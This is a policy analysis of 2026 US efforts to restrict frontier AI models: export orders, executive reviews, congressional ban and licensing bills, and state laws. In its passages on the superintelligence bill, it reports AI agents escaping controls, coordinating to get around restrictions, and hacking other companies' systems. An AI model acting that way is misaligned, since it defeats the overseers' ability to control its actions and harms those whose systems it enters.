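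Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not necessarily consult them before it sends an is-informed letter. His answer may be a good one for the EAR provision, which provides for such letters, but it does not clearly answer the members' question about ECRA, the other half of the legal basis.

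One congresswoman asked Kessler about a report that a chief executive had raised concerns about the models with the White House before the letter went out. He would not confirm the report, and said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also warned that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they bypass the voluntary reviews that Trump set up by executive order on 2 June (S&P Global, 2026).

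### How far the president's power reaches

The June order shows that an administration can stop a closed model without a vote, a public notice, a judge's approval or published evidence. Anthropic took the two models offline within hours of Lutnick's order. An EU withdrawal through the ordinary procedure would probably take most of a year.

This power has limits, however. Export law did not let Lutnick forbid Americans to use Fable, and they lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them from foreigners. A developer that checked its customers' citizenship in advance could respond to a similar letter by excluding only foreigners, and keep selling the model in the United States, its largest single market. Such a letter would also do little to restrict an open-weight model that people around the world had already downloaded.

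The order did not stop Anthropic from training new models, but it could have slowed that work by keeping foreign researchers away from the two models. Rozenshtein warned that this might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government. After two weeks, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos restriction.

Courts can act fast, but perhaps not fast enough to block an order issued late in 2026 before the year ends. In March the California judge blocked the first supply chain designation 17 days after Anthropic sued. If Commerce sent a new letter in mid-December and the company took as long to win an injunction, the order would still be in force at the new year.

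### Security measure, punishment or precedent for a moratorium

The government describes the order as a reluctant response to a dangerous product, and the dates fit this account fairly well. Officials acted after another company reported a weakness and, if their account is right, only after Anthropic had declined to act. The unnamed official told Axios on 12 June that the model had to stay locked until the government strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. Two weeks later, organisations that defend critical infrastructure were the first to get Mythos back, and the public got Fable back with a stronger filter. On 26 June OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, so officials were not worried about Anthropic alone.

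The technical evidence gives the government less support. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including some from OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and found that they could produce the results that had caused the alarm. It also says the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but Kessler did not offer Congress a competing technical finding when asked about the basis for the order. Officials may have been sincerely afraid on 12 June but misjudged how much Fable added to what attackers could already do.

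Others suspected retaliation. Three and a half months earlier, the same administration had tried to cut Anthropic out of the federal government, and a judge later found that it had done so to punish the company for its speech. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order as vindication of the Pentagon's decision to expel Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to impose export controls on models with comparable abilities.

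The settlement is hard to explain if the order was meant as punishment. In February officials had wanted Anthropic to give up its restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but none of the reported terms of 30 June mentions them. The order also came from a different department, after officials had been working with Anthropic on Mythos for two months. But a quick settlement does not rule out a punitive motive. In March, the day after formally designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, the Pentagon told the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The California judge thought officials might well have made a quiet deal once they had punished the company in public.

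Real alarm about cyberattacks, made worse by distrust, explains more of the record than either motive alone. If the administration had been on better terms with Anthropic, it might have settled for a private request, as it did with OpenAI two weeks later. A company's relations with the White House therefore affect whether a safety problem leads to a legal order, and a second such order against a more cooperative company is less likely than the danger of its models alone would suggest.

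David Krueger, an AI researcher who wants a global moratorium, drew a more hopeful conclusion in Townhall. He wrote that people had told him for years that a moratorium was politically impossible and that Trump would never accept one. Now a president who opposed regulation had said no to a company worth almost a trillion dollars, and the company had complied. Anthropic had objected that applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new frontier models, which Krueger said would be good.

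He is right about the narrower point. The June order showed that a US administration was willing to take a flagship American model off the market. The order contradicted the administration's own AI Action Plan, as the R Street Institute complained in *The Fable Fiasco*. An administration's general statements against regulation are therefore weak evidence of how it will respond to a specific security scare.

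But a moratorium would have to stop companies from building more capable models, and the June order left them free to do so. Commerce wanted to keep two finished models away from foreigners, and it negotiated their return from the first working day. Rozenshtein noted on 15 June that both sides had signalled that they wanted to resolve the dispute quickly, the government because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole US AI industry. Krueger himself called the order a stopgap and wondered whether it would prove a "flash in the pan". The administration had 18 days to turn the order into a general halt but instead arranged for Fable's return.

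## Executive Order 14409 and official requests to hold back models and research

The export order against Anthropic had legal force, but US officials have more often asked companies to hold back a model or a line of research, requests the companies could legally refuse. OpenAI agreed to one such request in June 2026 and released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days later than planned. Officials have reportedly also asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause research on breaking encryption, and neither company has announced a pause. Critics on both left and right call the system licensing in disguise, because a company that refuses must worry about an order like the one against Fable.

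### What the order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the export letter to Anthropic. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its review of new models concerns only their "cyber capabilities", such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Officials had 60 days to set up a voluntary process with three parts:

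1. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications, assesses a model with a classified benchmark. The agency's director decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

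Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days run only until the trusted partners get access to the model. Officials had planned a 90-day review, and reportedly shortened it to reassure a sceptical industry. But the order doesn't give a date for public release, define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so a developer and the government could agree to keep it from the public indefinitely.

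The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Trump could hardly have imposed one through this order, because it invokes no statute. Just Security expects that courts would have quickly blocked a permit system that had no statutory basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, also concludes that the order does not require licences, and warns that the review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

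This disclaimer gives companies limited protection. It covers only one section, and a later clause preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore use export law against Anthropic without violating the order. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on it if a review took longer than 30 days.

Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI had already given the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models for testing before and after release. The order added a central role for an intelligence agency and gave officials a say in who the first customers would be.

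### The unpublished framework

The administration had finalised the framework by 3 August, and the White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day. The official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates urged Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. The White House had not done so by the following day, CBS News reported.

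According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders still did not know in mid-October which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to do well on them without making it safer. It is harder to justify secrecy about the deadlines, the criteria and who makes the final decision. The secrecy also makes forecasting harder, because officials could tighten the review a great deal without anyone outside the process noticing.

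### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was ready before the framework existed. The company had been previewing the model with the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

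The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Altman also discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. Lutnick had sent the export letter to Anthropic only 12 days earlier, so Altman may have had it in mind even if Lutnick did not mention it.

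OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June. Altman publicly called this "bad news", because the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. He had told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The company's public announcement said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI also used the announcement to object to making the process a long-term default, saying it keeps the best tools from users, developers and businesses. The company had agreed to it as a short-term step because it believed this was the strongest path to a wider release, according to Fortune (2026).

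On 8 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day. Altman then told CNBC that OpenAI had made many changes during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the government's leadership had given it a green light.

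CNBC also reported in July that officials were choosing who would get early access to new models, while the White House denied that it approves releases. Both can be true in a narrow sense, because the order lets officials help choose early partners but gives them no power over a public release. Still, the denial is hard to reconcile with the case of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI wanted to release on 26 June but held back until the government agreed.

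### The argument that this is licensing

When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump White House, predicted that the voluntary programme would in practice be involuntary licensing. In FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, he concluded that events had proved him right. His main complaint was that nobody knew the requirements for a licence. He believed the administration itself did not know what safety standards would make it comfortable with a broad release. Eight days earlier, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) had described the same problem as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

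Adam Conner of the liberal Center for American Progress makes the fullest version of the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together the steps let the administration set the standard for a model, choose its first users and decide when the public gets it. In his view, the export order against Anthropic works as an implicit threat behind every later request, and OpenAI had certainly noticed it.

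Conner has argued that the government may need to act against a dangerous model, and he allows that the order against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. But he worries that a president can use this power in secret. For example, officials could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's in which the president's family had invested, or give the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. He wants Congress to require disclosure and court review.

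Those who call the review "voluntary" can reply that no law obliges a company to take part. A developer could decline the review, release its model and sue if the government retaliated. Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate. Just Security argues that the leading developers gain from helping to write the rules and from becoming trusted partners, because both make it harder for smaller competitors to catch up. An OpenAI executive had told Politico that the company would lobby for mandatory evaluations. So a company's agreement to a request is not, on its own, evidence of government coercion.

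The GPT-5.6 case is still better evidence for Conner's view than for the reply. OpenAI may well want mandatory testing under published rules, but it openly disliked the process it got and went through with it anyway. We don't know what would have happened if it had refused.

The best evidence would come from a developer releasing a model on schedule after officials asked it to wait. If the Commerce Department then sent an export letter, or agencies cancelled the company's contracts without another good reason, the review would effectively be a licensing system. If nothing happened, the government's description would be accurate, at least for that model. Publishing the framework would also help, especially if it lets officials extend a review or penalises developers for leaving the programme.

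Fable may already have been such a test if, as officials say, Anthropic refused to pause its release. Even then the case is ambiguous, because officials might have sent the export letter over the weakness in Fable's safeguards even if Anthropic had cooperated.

### The September accord and the December deadlines

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On the same day Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, so despite its name the accord covers ordinary frontier models as well as any future system that surpasses people.

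*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* (IANS) sets out its four layers. Each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor then assesses them, and a committee of independent board members oversees the process. The text adds that it may make sense over time to turn these steps into law.

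None of the four layers lets the government delay a model. The accord mainly commits companies to supervise themselves, so it is much weaker evidence of licensing than the handling of GPT-5.6. It could reduce the pressure for a restriction, because the administration could cite it after an accident. But if a company broke a promise it had signed alongside the president, officials could easily justify a harsher measure.

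In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members met the companies on 3 December to agree on dates, with SpaceX on the list of participants instead of xAI. According to CNA, the companies agreed to do the following by 31 December 2026:

- form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety;
- announce a process for internal controls, including controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

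They committed to having minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. The White House statement, as CNA reports it, includes no penalty for missing a date. If a company missed the December deadline, this would become clear only as the forecasting period ended, too late to cause a restriction within it.

### The request to pause cryptography research

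While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the two companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies paused.

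Unlike the request about GPT-5.6, this one concerns research inside the companies, before there is a product to release. A binding version would come closer to a ban on development than anything else the US government is known to have asked for. It would still be narrow, since the companies could keep training and selling general-purpose models.

In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" encryption standards. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. But they defended testing models' cryptographic abilities, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries.

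The statement does not mention the NSA's request, which The New York Times had reported. In Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the news agency AFP took the statement as apparent confirmation that the companies were continuing their tests. That is the natural reading, although the companies could have stopped some of the work without announcing it.

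If the companies did refuse, they have faced no visible punishment. The White House shared the statement on X, along with one from Clayton praising cooperation between the companies and the government. This is some evidence that a company can turn down a request, but it is less than a day old. The companies had also reported their findings promptly and restricted access to them, which addressed part of the government's concern about theft.

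| Request | Company's response | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the release of Fable 5, June 2026 (officials' account) | Anthropic left it on sale | Export order within three days of release |
| Limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, June 2026 | OpenAI complied and objected publicly | Public release after 13 days |
| Pause cryptography research, reported in December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause | No known penalty by 6 December |

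There may be more cases than these. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of it. He doesn't name the models or give dates, or say whether a rejection meant a short delay or a permanent halt, or whether the developer could have gone ahead anyway. If officials have repeatedly stopped releases and no company has defied them, Conner's description is probably right.

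The restriction question requires an official announcement, so secret rejections would not count. The limits on GPT-5.6 probably would not count either. For 13 days they restricted public access to the model as much as a ban would have, but OpenAI had accepted them voluntarily, at least in form, and its older models stayed available. The enacted-law question requires a statute, so no request could satisfy it.

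Requests probably make a formal order less likely as long as companies comply. Officials get the delay they want without defending an untested use of export law in court. A second export order before the end of the year would most plausibly come if a company refused to hold back a model that the NSA considered dangerous.

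## Bills in Congress to ban superintelligence or license advanced AI

Congress has not given officials a power meant for advanced AI, so those who want to stop a model have to rely on older laws or a company's cooperation. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human abilities and halt work on the leading models until a new federal department was ready to license them. If Congress enacted it in December, it would almost certainly satisfy the enacted-law question. But both versions are in committee, President Trump opposes the idea, and the Democrats who won the midterm elections do not take control until January.

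### The ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the bill as S. 5493 on 23 September. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives both numbers and names Yassamin Ansari of Arizona among the original House sponsors.

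The sponsors had announced the bill three weeks earlier, after several accidents over the summer. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes an incident that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, in which more than 1,000 AI agents at the company got onto the internet on their own and worked together to get around its restrictions.

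Under the bill, a system is superintelligent if it either exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors count overthrowing the federal government as disempowerment.

The first published definition was broader. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release for the introduced bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses "exceeds" and "most domains" instead. One can argue that current models already match people across a broad range of tasks, but it is harder to argue that they exceed people in most. Even the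 narrower wording doesn't settle whether the comparison is with an average adult or with the best expert in each field, and a current model might meet the definition if the comparison is with an average adult.

Trump's order renaming AI "super intelligence" also gave his science adviser until late November to propose a legal definition of the term. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that only Congress can write such a definition into statute. For now the order has no effect on the bill.

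The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds evading shutdown and unauthorised cyberattacks, and reports that the ban covers building, owning or funding such a system. Casar told reporters that the bill's limits on "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds more advanced AI without human input, were critical, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

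This clause could affect products now on sale more than the ban on superintelligence would. Sanders notes in his announcement that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all admitted that their AI hacked into other companies' systems. Read strictly, the clause would make any model that did this illegal as soon as the law took effect. The sponsors probably intend something milder, since they also want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which implies that a developer could keep a model after fixing it. The Tom's Guide article *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* also concludes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot.

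### The pause, and the licences after it

The pause would apply to any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act, although the head of the new department would adjust it every year. Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that many. The pause would therefore cover nearly every leading American model of the past three years, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers rarely publish their training figures, so the department would have to obtain them to determine exactly which systems the pause covered.

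According to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, or deploy one that was not yet released. People could keep using the models they already had, but developers could not retrain those models to correct faults. When Anthropic had to fix Fable in June, it trained a new filter. Under this bill, the company would first have had to establish that a filter is not part of the system.

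The pause would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. That would probably take more than a year, because the department would have to recruit AI specialists and write its rules from scratch. The Department of Homeland Security opened about three months after Congress created it in November 2002, but it was mostly a merger of 22 existing agencies.

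In this case, companies would press for a fully staffed regulator because every unfilled position would prolong the halt, whereas companies waiting to be regulated usually benefit when officials are slow. A president who disliked the law could try to end the halt early by declaring a small department complete.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Tom's Guide reports that the department could also order a dangerous system to be disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. This would be full licensing, which the president's June order on frontier models expressly disclaimed.

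Company decision-makers, and individuals outside any company, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke certain provisions, which the sponsors compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Under what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a company could lose its authorisation and forfeit assets and intellectual property, and HK01 reports that the government could force it to dissolve.

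Like Barnett's proposed training ban, the pause is a strong candidate under the enacted-law question but a weak one under the restriction question. The answer to the restriction question would depend on how the department applied the precursor clause, and the department would not exist for months.

### Supporters and opponents

Some of the bill's supporters work for companies it would stop from building superintelligence. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, who was not speaking for Google, thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is an existential catastrophe. Their support shows that some people inside AI companies share this fear, but the views of a few employees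 don't indicate what their employers will lobby for.

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argued in a statement from ITIF (2026) that banning advances would be "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower prices for families. Casar has replied that the bill would not pause all AI, and that he too is excited about medical breakthroughs. That answers part of the objection, since hospitals could keep the large models they use now and developers could still train small specialised ones. But the ban on fine-tuning would stop anyone from adapting a large model to a new medical task, and Castro's main concern is the better models that would not get built.

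The most common objection in Washington is that China would continue while the United States stopped. Sanders compares the problem to nuclear arms control, where Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev despite their differences, and the bill directs the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because Reagan's treaty bound both sides, while this pause would bind American developers from the first day, even without a treaty. The sponsors also propose export controls, which might slow foreign developers but could not stop them.

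Companies have also offered to regulate themselves. Casar replies that no other industry sets its safety rules by its own tolerance for risk. Sanders's office quotes past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and presents the bill as enforcing those promises. The bill goes much further, because each company promised to stop only under certain conditions and the bill would stop all of them immediately.

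Even groups that share the sponsors' fears have not fully supported the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. The sponsors will struggle to win Republican votes if an organisation founded on concern about AI will not endorse the ban.

### Who could stop a model, and on what evidence

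Other proposals would also let the government keep a model off the market, but they differ on who decides and what they must show. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in September 2025. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a programme to test advanced systems for dangerous behaviour. The text on Congress.wiki would bar anyone from deploying an advanced system without meeting the bill's requirements for developers, which include giving officials details of the system's training and architecture. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

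Hawley's prohibition penalizes developers that refuse to cooperate. A developer that handed over its model and documents could keep selling the model, at least until Congress passed a stronger law. The minimum fine is $365 million a year, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could afford if a court imposed no more than that.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft AI safety bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The bill would require the government to show an imminent catastrophic risk in court before blocking a model, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Howard Lutnick's export letter of 12 June, which gave no supporting facts, would not have met this standard. Safety advocates called the draft too weak.

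| Proposal | Who stops the model | What they must show | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause | Congress, through the law itself | Training above 10^25 operations | Until the new department is staffed and has rules |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: permanent ban | The new department, enforcing the law | Superintelligence or a precursor characteristic | No end date |
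| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Congress, through the law itself | The developer has not met its duties | Until the developer complies |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk | As long as the court's order stands |

The proposals differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. Sanders and Casar would keep a new model off the market until its developer had satisfied the department, so no models would be released if the regulator were overworked. Under Anthropic's draft, new models would go on sale unless officials could persuade a judge in time, and evidence of an imminent catastrophe may not exist until it is too late to act. Hawley's bill would at least produce test results that either side could use. It is also the least likely of the three to count as a ban or a heavy restriction, since a cooperative company would lose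 only time.

### How often bills become law

Most bills die in committee. The House and Senate each number their bills in order of introduction, so the numbers H.R. 10538 and S. 5493 imply that members had introduced about 16,000 bills by late September. The previous Congress enacted 274 laws in its two years. If this one passes about as many, fewer than 2% of its bills will become law.

This figure slightly understates how often bills succeed, because Congress often copies a small bill into a larger one. But it is much too high for a bill like this one, because many of those 274 laws named post offices or extended existing programmes. Few, if any, created a cabinet department and shut down the main activity of a leading industry over the president's objections.

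Other AI bills in this Congress have also been slow to advance. Hawley's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, and nine months later LegisLetter still listed that referral as the bill's latest action. Sanders's March 2026 bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), went to the same committee, which now also has S. 5493. Even a bill that passes one chamber can stall. In January the Senate passed a bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make them, but in August a tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026) still listed it as having passed only the Senate.

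Some Republicans want action. In June, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a long discussion draft of the Great American AI Act for comment before introducing a bill (Rep. Obernolte's office, 2026). In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. They cited the agents that had escaped from controlled environments, though their request does not amount to support for a ban.

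Bills that succeed usually take most of a year, but Congress can move much faster when its leaders agree. It passed the Patriot Act within days of the final bill's introduction in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. The 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned passed in seven weeks, after leaders attached it to a foreign aid package.

TikTok is the closer comparison, since Congress was threatening a digital product that about half of Americans used. Majorities in both parties supported that law, and the president wanted to sign it. But a statute may do little by itself. TikTok went offline for less than a day in January 2025, and Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement. A similar AI law could count as enacted without anyone losing access to a chatbot.

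### The December calendar

After 6 December, 18 weekdays remain in the year, excluding Christmas Day. Fourteen of them fall before Christmas, when members normally go home. In that time, a committee would have to release the bill, or party leaders would have to bypass the committee. Both chambers would then have to pass the same text, and in the Senate a minority can force a vote that needs 60 of the 100 senators. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If Congress sent him one after 18 December, it could become law in 2026 only with his signature.

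Trump would be very unlikely to sign such a bill. In September he told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, but the sponsors are far short of that.

If Congress passes any AI provision this month, it will most likely be in the defence bill, which has passed every year for more than six decades, usually in December. Leaders of the armed services committees negotiate the final text, and members then vote on the whole package with little chance to amend it. A provision that could not pass alone can therefore become law if the negotiators include it. They have reason to be cautious, because one bitterly disputed clause could sink a bill that pays for the armed forces. In December 2025 they left out a proposal to override state AI laws, even though Trump supported it.

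Negotiators might therefore accept limits on chip exports or rules for the military's own AI, but neither would satisfy either forecasting question. A pause on frontier models would need the consent of the Republican leaders who have let S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 sit in committee. A catastrophe in the next few days could change their minds, but even then they would probably try something narrower first, such as mandatory testing. The chance that Congress enacts a ban on advanced AI by 31 December is well below one in a thousand.

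The midterm elections have improved the bill's prospects only in the next Congress, which begins on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, according to HK01, and the next day Ansari called for the party to put a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda from "day 1". Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs.

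If anything, the result makes a December compromise less likely. Democrats who want strict rules can expect better terms in a few weeks, while Republicans have a last chance to pass the lighter rules they prefer. From January, Democratic committee chairs can hold hearings on a ban and bring it to a vote, which Republican chairs never had to do. Trump can still veto bills until January 2029.

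## State laws and local votes against data centres

States and towns can restrict AI without the president's signature, and in 2026 they did more than Congress. California, New York and Illinois now have laws on frontier models, although none of them lets officials block a release. Limits on data centres have gone further. On 3 November voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local measures, and the governors of New York, Oregon and Texas all paused permits during the year. These pauses have so far delayed a small share of planned computing power, and nobody has lost access to a model because of them.

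### How states gave up the power to stop a model

California came closest to controlling model releases. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and would have forbidden developers to release one that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. Developers would also have needed a way to shut their models down completely.

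Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. They dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and lowered the standard from "reasonable assurance" of safety to "reasonable care". They also limited the attorney general's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm occurred, though the attorney general could still sue over an imminent threat to public safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. He argued that a rule based on size would give the public false confidence, because smaller models can be dangerous too.

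The replacement, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, has no ban on risky releases and no shutdown requirement. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its framework. A company that had promised not to release a model above some level of danger could therefore be fined for doing so, but companies write their own frameworks and can change them.

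New York's RAISE Act lost its strongest clause after the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's law.

Illinois copied this disclosure approach in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, and added yearly independent audits. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) explains that a developer must publish a report on a new model before or when deploying it. The developer must also report if a model, outside a controlled test, deceives it to evade oversight in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The developer still decides whether to release the model. The first duties,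 including a prohibition on false statements about catastrophic risk, start on 1 January 2027, and most start in 2028, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

State laws can have national effects. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market. Anyone can also read a safety report published for Illinois. No state has banned frontier models, but by the same logic, a ban in California alone would hurt a developer badly. It might also count under the enacted-law question, which accepts a ban covering "a substantial portion" of a country's territory, although a strict reader could insist that the national government enact it.

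### Federal attempts to override state laws

Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws with federal law, known as preemption, have failed more than once. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have halted enforcement of state AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision on 1 July, after Republican governors and child-safety groups joined Democrats in opposing it. Negotiators kept a similar proposal out of the defence bill that December.

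President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, explain that the order also threatens the broadband funding of states that keep such laws. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, so this approach depends on judges and on how much a state needs the money. Seven months later, Illinois passed its law with support from both parties.

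The order asks White House staff to draft a bill preempting state AI laws, but tells them to leave states most of their power over AI computing infrastructure. The administration was therefore willing to let states regulate data centres, even though it wants to stop them from regulating models.

The midterm elections have made broad federal preemption of state laws less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier models, so that it overrides only state laws less strict than its own rules. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not accepted the changes. If a bill with her changes passed, states could still set stricter rules than the federal ones.

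### What voters decided in November

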